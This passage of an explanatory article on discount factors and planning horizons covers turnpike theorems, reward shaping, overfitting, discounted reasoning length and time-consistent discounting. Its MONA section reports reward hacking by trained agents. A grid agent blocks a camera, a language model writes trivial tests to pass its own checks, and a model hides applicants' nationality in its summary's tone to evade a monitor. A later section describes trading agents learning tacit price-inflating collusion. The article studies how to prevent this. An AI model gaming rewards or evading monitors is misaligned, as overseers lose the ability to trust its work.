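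A modified result still holds. If γ is close enough to 1, the rule that the discounted agent applies at any given step, such as the tenth, gives the best risk-adjusted long-run average when applied forever. How close γ must be may depend on the step. Pitera and Stettner state this for processes in which every action can lead from any state to any other in a single step, and add that weaker conditions suffice.

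### Plans with an end date

The discussion so far has assumed unlimited time. Many real plans end at a fixed date, and the best action then depends on how much time is left. In the distracting problem with H = 50 and a small reward of 0.1, an agent with γ = 0.97 and unlimited time sets out for the larger reward. It still does so with 67 steps left, but with 66 it stays because it would have too little time to collect the larger reward after the journey.

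*Turnpikes and Random Walk* (Piunovskiy, 2021) reviews the turnpike theorem. In a finite Markov decision process with γ below 1, there is a number K such that, whenever more than K steps remain, the best first action in the finite-horizon problem is also a best action in the infinite-horizon one. The name refers to toll motorways, which a long drive follows for most of the distance, whatever the exact destination, and leaves only near the end.

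The proof compares the value of the finite problem with that of the endless one. Each extra time step multiplies the largest possible difference between them by at most γ. In the endless problem, every inferior action falls short of the best by at least some fixed amount. Once the difference between the two problems is less than half that amount, no inferior action can look best in the finite problem. This holds even if the agent receives a final reward that depends on where it ends up, although the size of the reward affects K.

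The agent needs more time when two actions are almost equally good. With γ = 0.96, just above the threshold of 0.955, the agent in the distracting problem needs 84 steps instead of 67 before it will set out. If two actions are exactly equally good in the endless problem, only one of them may be right in the finite one, and the agent can't determine which from the theorem.

Without discounting, the theorem can fail because extra time may not bring the two problems closer together. Piunovskiy proves a version for the case where an extra step eventually adds the same amount of reward from every starting state. In that case, the first actions of a long plan are ones that achieve the best long-run average reward.

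Energy planners face this problem when they use computer models to choose which power stations to build over several decades, because the models have to stop at some final year. *Optimising for the long game* (Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting distortions, called end effects. Close to the final year, a model tends to favour gas turbines, which are cheap to build and expensive to run, over wind, solar or hydropower, whose benefits would mostly come after the model stops. The decision horizon is the shortest planning period for which end effects don't change the first decision.

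Ruiz Manuel and colleagues illustrate the effect of the discount rate with an example adapted from a 1984 paper by James Bean and Robert Smith. A planner must choose between two projects. The yearly cost of one rises steadily, while the other's swings above and below the same line by a fixed amount. At a discount rate of zero, the cheaper project keeps changing however far the planner extends the end year, because each new swing is large enough to reverse the ranking. At 3 per cent, later swings count for less and less, and the choice settles after about 17 years. A rate of −1 per cent gives later swings more weight and makes the switching worse.

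A higher discount rate thus makes long-range planning easier, but it does so by giving less weight to people who live later. A cost of €1,000 in 2050 counts as €671 in 2010 at a rate of 1 per cent, and as €22 at 10 per cent. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues report that higher rates often delay low-carbon technologies in these models. Planners can also credit each power station for the working life it has left when the model ends, which reduces end effects but doesn't remove them. The more direct remedy is to run the model past the year of interest. The review found that only 15 of the 181 studies that described their methods clearly enough did this.

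### Paying for information

Gathering information is a common kind of investment in the future. A test uses resources now and helps only if it improves a later decision, so a low γ should discourage it. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) reports a relevant experiment in which programs could make as many noisy observations as they liked, with a penalty for each, before committing to an answer.

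In the Diagnosis task, the program had to identify one of four conditions using tests that were right 80 per cent of the time. It lost 1 for each test, earned 10 for a correct answer and lost 50 for a wrong one. In Bandit, it inspected four options, losing 0.5 per inspection, then chose one, earning 10 for the best and 1 for any other. In Tiger, a standard puzzle with two possible states, it lost 100 for a mistake. One planner used only these rewards and penalties, while an information-seeking planner added a reward for reducing its uncertainty. Each figure below is the average number of observations over 500 attempts, with the success rate in brackets.

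| Task and planner | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, information-seeking | 5.82 (86.4%) | 6.08 (89.2%) | 9.88 (97.2%) | 9.74 (97.4%) |
| Diagnosis, reward-only | 5.88 (88.0%) | 6.04 (88.2%) | 5.77 (90.2%) | 5.83 (89.6%) |
| Bandit, information-seeking | 2.06 (59.2%) | 2.06 (60.4%) | 4.95 (85.6%) | 5.22 (86.2%) |
| Bandit, reward-only | 2.11 (64.0%) | 2.05 (63.4%) | 2.38 (63.6%) | 3.49 (70.0%) |
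| Tiger, information-seeking | 4.10 (99.4%) | 4.26 (99.8%) | 4.38 (99.2%) | 4.21 (100%) |
| Tiger, reward-only | 2.75 (99.0%) | 4.20 (99.6%) | 4.12 (99.8%) | 4.09 (99.6%) |

Lowering γ from 1 to 0.9 cut the information-seeking planner's observations by 40 per cent in Diagnosis and 61 per cent in Bandit. Its success rate fell by 11 and 27 percentage points respectively, far more than chance would explain with 500 attempts. Almost all of the change came between 0.99 and 0.95. Cooper and Velasquez say in their main text that performance is robust across these discount factors, but their results support that only for Tiger. They also expected discounting to make the planner gather slightly more information early on, because information gained at the current step is not discounted, but in Diagnosis and Bandit it gathered less overall.

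Cooper and Velasquez's explanation is that discounting shortens the effective horizon below the number of observations the task requires. The loss from delay is consistent with this. For a planner that is nearly sure of earning 10, one more observation delays the reward by a step, which reduces its discounted value by about 1 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.1 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9, this loss roughly doubles the total penalty for a test in Diagnosis and triples it for an inspection in Bandit. In Tiger, listening is still worthwhile because the possible loss is 100.

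In Diagnosis, the reward-only planner ran about six tests at every γ, so raising γ did not help it. Both planners search only a limited number of steps ahead, and a planner won't run another test if the benefit falls beyond that limit, however much weight it gives the future.

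## When the planner's objective is shorter than the goal it serves

A designer can judge a program by one discount factor and have it plan with another. For example, the designer of a warehouse robot may care about a year of deliveries but have the robot count only rewards in the next few minutes, because short plans take less computation. The year of deliveries is the long-run objective, the standard by which the designer judges the robot's whole course of action. The robot's own objective is myopic, meaning that it counts only immediate or very near rewards. The mismatch often worsens long-run results, but under some conditions it does no harm, and under others the short objective gives better long-run results than the long one.

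### Crediting each step with what it leads to

Suppose an agent can take 5 now, or take nothing now and receive 9 at the next step. The designer's discount factor is 0.9, so waiting is worth 8.1 and is the better choice. An agent that counts only the current reward compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5.

The designer can correct this without lengthening the agent's horizon by adding the discounted long-run value of the next state to each action's reward. Waiting leads to a state worth 9, which adds 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Taking the 5 leads to a state worth nothing, so it adds nothing. The agent still looks only one step ahead, but it now compares 5 with 8.1 and waits. The same correction works in any Markov decision process, because an action's long-run value is its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. However, someone has to know the long-run values already.

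In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a related result about reward shaping, the practice of adding bonuses to help a program learn faster. A careless bonus can lead the program to collect bonuses instead of doing its task, but they showed that a bonus of the form γh(s′) − h(s) never changes which policies are best. Here h is any function that scores states, s is the current state and s′ is the next one. The agent gains a state's score when it enters and loses it when it leaves, so over an endless run the discounted bonuses add up to −h(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, whatever the agent does. If h gives the true long-run values, the shaped reward in the example is 0 + 8.1 − 8.1 = 0 for waiting and 5 + 0 − 8.1 = −3.1 for taking the 5. With this h, the best action always has a shaped reward of zero and any worse action has a negative one, so the agent only needs to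 compare shaped rewards one step ahead.

This guarantee holds for any h only if the agent keeps the designer's discount factor. An agent that looks only one step ahead needs accurate scores. If the designer values the waiting state at 5 instead of 9, the credit is only 4.5 and the agent takes the immediate 5 instead of waiting. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) studies agents between these extremes, which plan with a discount factor of λγ and receive (1 − λ)γh(s′) as credit for the later rewards they no longer foresee. If every score is within ε of the true value, shortening the horizon reduces the agent's return by at most ε × ((1 − λγ)/(1 − γ))². With γ = 0.9, that is about 30ε when λ is 0.5 and 100ε when the agent looks only one step ahead.

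These are worst cases, and an inaccurate h can still work well if it ranks the states correctly. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, an agent on a chain of ten positions should always go right, but halving its discount factor made it behave myopically. Scores from an agent that moved at random restored the right behaviour, while scores from the myopic agent did not. The random agent earned less from the starting position, but its scores rose and fell along the chain much as the true values did.

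### Why a shorter horizon can serve the goal better

An agent that must estimate the effects of its actions from limited data has another reason to plan over a short horizon. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that in this situation a lower discount factor can give better results by the designer's long-run measure, without added credits.

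In a small example, action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0.9. Each leads with equal probability to a state with reward 1 or a state with reward 0, and then back to the start, so A is better by 0.1. The agent doesn't know these probabilities and estimates them after trying each action twice. With probability 5/16, B will by chance have reached the rewarding state more often than A. A planner with γ = 0.99 then prefers B, and keeps choosing it if it gets no more data. A planner with γ below 0.1 always chooses A, because no difference in the estimates can outweigh the 0.1 difference in immediate reward.

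The same planner also ignores real differences. If B always led to the rewarding state and A never did, B would be better by about 0.89 at γ = 0.99, but the planner with γ below 0.1 would still choose A, however much data it had.

Jiang and colleagues generalized the argument by fixing the rewards and counting the policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 only one policy qualifies, barring ties, because the agent takes the highest immediate reward in each state. The set never loses a member as γ rises, and near 1 it contains almost every policy. With ten states and two actions, it grows from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A planner choosing among few policies has little room to overfit, or mistake noise in the data for real patterns.

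They also proved an upper limit on the loss, which adds the loss from short-sightedness to the loss from estimation error. If no reward exceeds 1, the loss from short-sightedness is at most the designer's effective horizon minus the planner's. For a designer with γ = 0.99 and a planner with γ = 0.9, this is 100 − 10 = 90. The limit on the loss from estimation error grows with the square of the planner's effective horizon and with the number of candidate policies, but halves when the data quadruple. The best planning factor therefore tends to be an intermediate value and to rise with the amount of data. The combined limit is too loose to use for choosing that factor, since with ten observations of each action in each state it exceeds the largest possible loss.

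To test the pattern, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions. For each problem, they drew 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 runs of ten steps. They estimated a model from each dataset, found the best policy for that model at eleven discount factors between 0 and 0.99, and scored each policy in the true problem using a discount factor of 0.99. The best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed below about 0.65 even with 50 runs. Choosing the factor by testing on held-out data worked nearly as well as the best fixed factor at every dataset size.

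Problems like these favor short horizons. Every state offers some reward and every action can lead to any of five states, so few good plans require giving up reward for many steps. By contrast, in the distracting problem with a 50-step journey, a planner with γ below 0.955 never sets out, even with perfect data. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, assumed an accurate model and identified features of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss from a short horizon.

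Later work has mostly refined the explanation. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that nobody had shown how quickly the set of candidate policies grows with γ. If the set jumps from a few policies to nearly all of them at a single value of γ, an intermediate γ gives little protection. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) studied programs that learn values directly from experience. They proved that, for several standard methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding an explicit penalty, of the kind statisticians use against overfitting, to the quantity the program minimises. How much a lower γ helped depended on the size and distribution of the data, and on how quickly the starting point stops affecting the process. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022)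 extends the analysis to programs that learn only from a fixed dataset. A lower γ is better when the dataset is small or covers the relevant situations poorly.

### Discounting to shorten a language model's reasoning

A designer may also lower γ because delay is undesirable. Language models that reason at length before answering use more computing time, and training that rewards only correct answers can make their reasoning even longer. Ayoub and colleagues counter this by discounting every token of reasoning, though the designer still judges the model by its accuracy alone.

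They applied the discount only to the reasoning, and only to the reward for a correct answer. They kept a separate reward for formatting the answer correctly at full value. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 per cent. The model sometimes left out tags that the checking program needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also penalised the model for moving too far from a recent version of itself, because it could otherwise learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

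The table gives results for two of the four models they trained.

| Model and test | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, undiscounted | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
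| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

Answers from the other two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, became 13 to 22 per cent shorter, also with little or no loss of accuracy. Phi-4's accuracy rose on the two competition tests, but AIME 2025 has only thirty problems, so a five-point rise there is between one and two more correct answers. The reductions in length are much larger and appear on every test.

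The accuracy matched partly because of how Ayoub and colleagues chose γ. For each model and training set, they tried several values, discarded those that lowered accuracy in training and, of the rest, kept the one that gave the shortest answers. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, lower values of γ shortened answers but could reduce accuracy. At γ = 0.9999, cutting 100 tokens from every answer offsets a relative fall of about 1 per cent in the number of correct answers, while at γ = 0.999 it offsets a fall of nearly 10 per cent. Setting γ too low sacrifices some long but correct reasoning, and the designer has to search for a suitable value again for each new model and set of problems.

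### Short horizons against gamed rewards

In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a short horizon protects the agent from errors in its data. It can also protect the designer from errors in the reward. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer would reject. Designers usually respond by changing the reward, which works only if somebody notices the behaviour. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a way to prevent hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a check and later taking advantage of that, even when nobody can recognise them.

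Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early action with the rewards that follow it, which is how an agent learns that disabling a check leads to more reward. MONA trains each action only on the reward at that step plus an approval score, which is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer judges this without seeing what the action led to. The agent therefore gets no reward for setting up a later trick unless the overseer thinks the first move is a good idea in itself.

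The approval score plays the same role as the long-run credit in the choice between 5 and 9, but it is designed to differ from the true long-run value. If the reward has a flaw, the true long-run value of disabling the check includes the reward from the hack. Adding that value to a one-step agent's reward would teach it to hack, just as a long horizon would. MONA instead uses a forecast of what will serve the designer's purpose.

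Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In Camera Dropbox, a small grid game, the agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes. If blocking takes ten extra steps, the agent loses 0.1 but gains 1 for the second box. Agents with long horizons learned to block the camera, while the one-step agent, with approval scores computed from the intended behaviour, pushed in a single box. When the researchers added noise to the scores, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but at some horizons it still performed well without hacking.

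In the second setting, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, for instance with the same expected output every time, and code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high measured reward, but its code scored low on a separate set of good tests. In ten training runs of each method, MONA produced a lower measured reward but better code.

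In the remaining setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality on the form did not affect its performance.

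The hack returned when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on results. They had a frozen copy of the model finish each loan application and used the resulting score as the approval for the summary. The model in training soon learned to steer the frozen copy through the summary's tone. An overseer who waits for results before giving approval therefore restores the incentive that MONA is meant to remove.

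A MONA agent is unlikely to learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise in advance. An example is the move the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 that expert commentators first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. MONA also doesn't stop hacks that need only one step, such as code that lists the expected outputs, and the agent still gains by making an action look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought better monitoring was enough. They tested MONA only in settings they had designed to invite hacking, and both language-model tasks had only two steps.

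Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with approval from a trained program instead of a perfect overseer. Using the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released for neural-network agents, he also confirmed their published figures, in which agents hacked in 91.5 per cent of games after ordinary training and in none after MONA. He did not repeat the training runs, so this is not a replication. His own best agent with a trained overseer never hacked either, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9 per cent of games, compared with 99.9 per cent under perfect approval.

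Heath trained his agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each experiment once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack, as he acknowledges, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that the method still prevents it when the overseer is imperfect. His trained overseer also scored actions partly by how likely they were to belong to a hack. This scoring required knowledge of what the hack looked like, and MONA is attractive mainly because its overseer doesn't need that knowledge.

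### A market in which the horizon hardly matters

Shortening the horizon works in Camera Dropbox because the hack reduces reward at first and increases it only later. When undesirable behaviour is rewarded immediately, a myopic agent has as much reason to engage in it as a far-sighted one. Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2025) analysed such a case in a financial market in *The Invisible Handshake*. In each round, one agent buys or sells shares. The other, the market maker, takes the opposite side and decides how strongly trades move the price. Each agent measures its wealth as its cash plus the value of its shares at the current price.

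The trades bring no expected profit, because they take place at the price expected for the next round. An agent's expected gain over one round is therefore the number of shares it holds times the expected rise in price. Both agents hold shares, so both gain if purchases push the price up by more than sales push it down. In simulations, agents that looked only one round ahead learned, without communicating, to trade in a way that kept driving the price above the level that outside news would justify.

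Foscari and colleagues then replaced the one-round objective with the long-run growth rate of wealth. A strategy can do well on one objective and badly on the other. Suppose a purchase raises the price by 50 per cent, a sale lowers it by 40 per cent, and both are equally likely. The price rises by an average of 5 per cent a round, which appeals to a myopic agent. But one purchase and one sale together multiply the price by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over many rounds the price falls and a far-sighted agent gains nothing from the strategy. Both objectives still improve when purchases move the price more and sales move it less, so pursuing either one leads towards the same region of strategies, in which the price keeps rising relative to its justified level.

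The model leaves out risk aversion, regulation and competition among many different traders, and Foscari and colleagues present it as evidence of an incentive, not as a forecast of real prices. The incentive exists only when there are shares to own. In a prediction market, every bet that an event will happen has a matching bet that it won't, so total holdings are zero and a price rise only moves wealth from one side to the other. Traders then no longer share an interest in higher prices, and leaving the price alone is an equilibrium.

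## Which discount functions keep an agent to its plan

Whether an agent keeps to its plan depends on whether the relative weights it gives to two future dates change as those dates approach. A warehouse robot that counts only the next few minutes of rewards may give no weight to a delivery due at 9:10 when it plans at 9:00, but count it in full at 9:05. It may then drop its original plan. The orchard owner with present bias also drops a plan, while the islander who eats the whole fish stock never does.

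### How a reversal happens

Suppose an agent can choose 100 at some date or 150 one step later. The table gives the value of each reward as the dates approach, first with the hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + t) and then with exponential weights for γ = 0.9.

| Steps until the 100 arrives | 100, hyperbolic | 150, hyperbolic | 100, exponential | 150, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 12.5 | 34.9 | 47.1 |
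| 5 | 16.7 | 21.4 | 59.0 | 79.7 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 37.5 | 81.0 | 109.4 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 90 | 121.5 |
| 0 | 100 | 75 | 100 | 135 |

From ten steps away, the hyperbolic agent prefers the 150. One step before the 100 arrives, it values the two equally, and when the 100 arrives, it takes it. This is a preference reversal, since the agent's choice changes even though the rewards have not changed and it has learned nothing about them. The exponential agent values the 150 at 1.35 times the 100 at every distance.

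The hyperbolic agent reverses its choice because the relative weight it gives the two dates changes as they approach. Ten steps before the earlier date, it gives that date 12/11, or about 1.09, times the weight of the later one. When the earlier date arrives, it gives that date twice the weight. It will therefore change its mind whenever the later reward is between 1.09 and 2 times as large as the earlier one. If the later reward were 105, the agent would choose the 100 all along, and if it were 250, the agent would always wait. For the quasi-hyperbolic weights used earlier (β = 0.6, δ = 0.99), this range is about 1.01 to 1.68.

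An agent is time-consistent if it later ranks its remaining options as it did earlier, provided it has learned nothing new. Lattimore and Hutter define this precisely by allowing the agent a separate set of weights at every step. The agent is time-consistent if, in every possible environment, the best policies under any two steps' weights prescribe the same action in every situation that can still arise. A policy covers all situations, so an agent can react to news without being inconsistent. Someone who plans a picnic if the day is dry, and cancels it when it rains, has followed the policy.

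The definition requires consistency in every possible environment, so hyperbolic weights count as time-inconsistent even if the agent never meets a choice that makes it reverse its plan.

### The general condition

Let wₖ(t) be the weight that the agent gives, at step k, to a reward arriving at step t. This notation is more general than the discount function D(t), because it lets the weights depend on the calendar date as well as on the delay. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent is time-consistent exactly when, for every later step k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

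wₖ(t) = αₖ · w₀(t) for every date t from k onwards.

In other words, the agent's later weights must be a rescaling of its first ones.

For one half of the proof, suppose all the weights at step k are αₖ times the original ones. Then the value of every remaining plan is αₖ times its value under the original weights. Multiplying every value by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, so the agent has no reason to revise its plan.

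The other half starts from an agent that is consistent and shows that its weights must have this form:

1. Take any two dates s and t, neither earlier than k, that both have some weight at step 0. Offer the agent a reward r at date s or a reward r′ at date t, with the sizes chosen so that it is indifferent at step 0. Then w₀(s)·r = w₀(t)·r′.
2. The agent must still be indifferent at step k. Suppose it then preferred r, even slightly. One could raise r′ by an amount too small to alter that preference, and the agent would choose r′ at step 0 and r at step k, which is a reversal. The same argument rules out a preference for r′. Hence wₖ(s)·r = wₖ(t)·r′.
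3. Dividing the second equation by the first gives wₖ(s)/w₀(s) = wₖ(t)/w₀(t). This holds for any pair of dates, so the ratio is the same for all of them, and that common ratio is αₖ.
4. A date that has no weight at step 0 must have none at step k. Otherwise the agent would at first prefer a tiny reward at a date that counts to a large one at the date that doesn't, and could later prefer the large one.

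This half of the proof uses only choices between two dated rewards, with no chance involved. So an agent that never reverses such a choice will never abandon a plan, however many actions and random events the plan involves.

### Strotz's theorem

Strotz's result follows when the weights depend only on delay, so that wₖ(t) = D(t − k). Apply the condition at step 1:

D(t − 1) = α₁ · D(t) for every t from 1 onwards.

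Each further step of delay therefore multiplies the weight by γ = 1/α₁. Since D(0) = 1, this gives D(t) = γ^t. Conversely, exponential weights meet the condition, because γ^(t−k) is γ^t multiplied by γ^(−k), and the factor γ^(−k) is the same for every date t. So among weights that depend only on delay, only exponential ones keep an agent to its plan in every environment.

An agent that doesn't discount at all (γ = 1) is also time-consistent. An agent that counts only the current reward is not, but its inconsistency is mild because it never reverses a preference. At step 0 it is indifferent between everything that might happen at step 1, and when it reaches step 1 it prefers some of those outcomes to others.

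### Weights tied to the calendar

The general condition allows far more than exponential discounting. An agent can assign any weights to calendar dates and will be consistent if those weights stay the same as time passes, in which case every αₖ equals 1. Apart from rescaling, all consistent weights have this form.

A fixed end date is one way to keep an agent to its plan. An agent that counts every reward in full until the end of 2040, and none afterwards, gives the year 2035 the same weight in 2030 as it did in 2025. A moving window doesn't keep the agent to its plan. For example, an agent with H = 10 might have to choose between a reward of 1 at step 9 and a reward of 5 at step 10. At step 0 its window covers steps 0 to 9, so it ignores the 5 and plans to take the 1. At step 1 the window reaches step 10, and the agent switches to the 5. This agent becomes more willing to wait as time passes,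 unlike the hyperbolic agent, which becomes less willing. An agent that keeps revising its plan in this direction can postpone collecting a reward forever, even though each change may look like an improvement.

Even hyperbolic weights are consistent if they are fixed to calendar dates. For example, a saver might at age 20 give a reward t years later the weight 1/(1 + t), and keep the weights for those dates for life. At 20, a year's delay halves the value of a reward. At 30, it reduces the value by a twelfth, and at 60 by about a fortieth. The saver grows more patient with age, but the weights set at 20 already account for this, so the saver never changes a plan.

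Lattimore and Hutter, in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, hold that discount functions that change with age describe people best. A saver who grows more patient with age is consistent if their younger self already gave the later years the same relative weights that their older self uses. Without that agreement, an agent can be inconsistent even if it discounts exponentially at every step, as Frederick and colleagues point out. Suppose an agent uses γ = 0.9 today and γ = 0.6 from tomorrow on, and must choose between 100 tomorrow and 150 the day after. Today it values these at 90 and 121.5, so it plans to wait. Tomorrow it will value them at 100 and 90, so it will take the 100.

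Suppose instead that today's weights already include a factor of 0.6 for the interval between tomorrow and the day after. The agent then values the rewards at 90 and 81 today, plans to take the 100, and does so. The discount rate varies over time in both cases, but only the first agent changes its plan. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* studies agents of the first kind, which maximise a different discounted sum at every step.

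Summaries of Strotz often blur this distinction. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, credit him with showing that "time-variant discount rates imply dynamically inconsistent preferences". That is true of rates that vary with the distance from the present, but not of rates that vary with the calendar date, provided the agent applies the same rate to a given year no matter when it plans.

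### What a small inconsistency costs

Few real agents meet the condition exactly. Computers round their numbers, and a program that discounts exponentially may still have to stop its search after a set number of steps. Lattimore and Hutter show that small departures from consistency do little harm. They measure the harm as regret, which is the value of the best plan at step 0 minus the value of what the agent actually does when it plans afresh at every step. Both values use the weights of step 0. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1,

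regret ≤ ε + Δ(0, T) + [Δ(0, 1) + Δ(1, 2) + … + Δ(T − 1, T)].

Here Δ(j, k) is the total difference between the weights at steps j and k over all dates from the later step onwards. T is the first step at which the rest of the original plan is worth no more than ε.

The terms in the square brackets bound the value lost by replanning. At each step the agent follows its current best plan, so it departs from that plan only when it makes a new one with slightly different weights. Since no reward exceeds 1, changing the weights by a total of Δ changes the difference in value between two plans by at most Δ. Each time the agent replans, it therefore loses at most as much value as the total change in the weights since the last plan. The remaining two terms account for what happens after step T.

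Rescaling all the weights at one step changes no choices, so one can first rescale each later set of weights to match the original as closely as possible. For an exponential agent the match is perfect, so every Δ is zero and the regret is zero. If γ = 0.99 and rounding makes each weight wrong by up to one part in a million, the differences add up to less than 0.02, while the most the agent could earn is 100.

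A limited search depth can do more damage. If a program uses γ = 0.9 and looks 50 steps ahead, the bound is about 0.10, while the greatest possible value is 9.9. If it looks only 10 steps ahead, the bound is 4.5 and the greatest possible value is 6.5, so the bound offers little protection. With a window of H steps and no discounting inside it, the bound is 2H, which gives no guarantee because it is twice the most the agent could earn within the window.

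Lattimore and Hutter also prove that the bound is tight, meaning that some agents lose nearly as much as it allows. Their example is an agent that ignores the current reward and gives every later date before a deadline the same small weight δ. At any step it can start to collect a reward close to 1 per step, and this reward rises very slightly the longer it waits to start. Since the current step never counts, the agent always prefers to start at the next one and ends up with almost nothing. Its weights shift by only δ from one step to the next. With δ = 0.01 and a deadline 100 steps away, both the bound and the loss are about 1, which is nearly everything the agent could have gained.

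So no general bound in these terms could be much lower, although most agents will lose less than the bound. The example also shows that small shifts are harmless only if their sum is small. Rounding errors on exponential weights have a small sum because they shrink along with the weights.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Strotz's theorem needs time invariance as a premise, and people who apply it often forget this. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three conditions that are easy to confuse. They involve three choices between $100 and a larger sum a week later:

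| Name of the choice | When the person chooses | Date of the $100 | Date of the larger sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Today | Today | In one week |
| Distant | Today | In four weeks | In five weeks |
| Repeat | Four weeks from now | That same day | One week after that |

Stationarity means that the near and distant choices, both made at the same time, match. Postponing both payments equally doesn't change their ranking. Time consistency means that the distant and repeat choices match. These concern the same two calendar dates, but the person considers them at different times. Time invariance means that the near and repeat choices match, so a person facing the same delays on a different day chooses the same way.

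Any two of these conditions imply the third. If the near choice matches both the distant choice and the repeat choice, then those two must match each other, and the same reasoning works for the other two pairs of conditions. Halevy's proof applies this reasoning to every pair of dates and amounts. A person can therefore satisfy all three conditions, only one, or none, but never exactly two.

| Weights | Stationarity | Time invariance | Time consistency |
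|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, constant γ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hyperbolic, quasi-hyperbolic or moving window | No | Yes | No |
| Fixed end date, or hyperbolic by calendar date | No | No | Yes |
| Exponential, with a new γ at each step | Yes | No | No |
| Hyperbolic, with a new κ at each step | No | No | No |

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that time consistency has some intuitive appeal but stationarity has none. In one of his examples, a person's wish for wine on a certain day violates stationarity, yet the person and their future self agree about whether to have wine that day. Strotz's birthday champagne is similar, and it is hard to see what is wrong with giving one date the same extra weight all year round. Whether rationality requires time consistency is a separate dispute.

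Writers use these names differently. Ahmed uses "stationarity" for time invariance. Frederick and colleagues call time invariance "stationary discounting" and use "constant discounting" for exponential weights at a single moment. Lattimore and Hutter call time-invariant weights "sliding". Schwarz notes that economists who use "stationarity" for a condition on preferences at one moment define it in two different ways. Whether stationarity implies time consistency therefore depends on the definition.

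### Choices made on a single day

Much of the evidence that people discount hyperbolically comes from studies that ask each person about several delays on one occasion. Richard Thaler's 1981 paper contains two well-known cases. In the first, some people may prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but nobody would prefer one apple in a year to two in a year and a day. The second is the survey already described, in which the money was imaginary.

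Both cases concern stationarity alone. Someone who chooses one apple today, and two apples in a year and a day, has answered the near and distant questions differently, but at the same time. Finding out whether they would reverse the distant choice would require asking them again in a year. A 1995 study by Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein also concerns only stationarity. Collins, in *Exponential discounting anomalies*, reports that 34 of its 36 subjects switched to the smaller, earlier reward as the delays to both rewards became shorter. Frederick and colleagues list this study among those that found reversals only between choices made at the same time. They note an "implicit belief" in this literature that the same people, brought back a month later, would also reverse their earlier choice. That belief is justified if time invariance holds, but a study conducted on one day can't test whether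 it does.

Halevy gives an example of how the inference can fail. A student who doesn't yet trust the experimenter takes $100 today instead of $110 next week, but would rather have $110 in five weeks than $100 in four, since both of those payments depend on the experimenter's return. When the experimenter returns four weeks later, the student now trusts the experimenter and waits for the $110, as planned. The student's choices on the first day violated stationarity, but the student never changed their mind.

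The answers people give on a single day may not come from a discount function. In Thaler's survey, people wanted on average $60 in a year instead of $15 now, but only $4,000 instead of $3,000. Frederick and colleagues convert these answers into annual rates of 139 and 29 per cent for the same delay. They also describe an experiment in which Daniel Read (2001) measured the discount rate for a 24-month period and for each of its three eight-month parts. The rates for the three parts were about equal, so people did not discount the later months less steeply. But the three rates combined implied more discounting than people applied to the 24 months as a whole. If people discount more when a period is divided up, annual rates will be higher for short delays than for long ones, as they were in Thaler's survey, even without a hyperbolic discount function.

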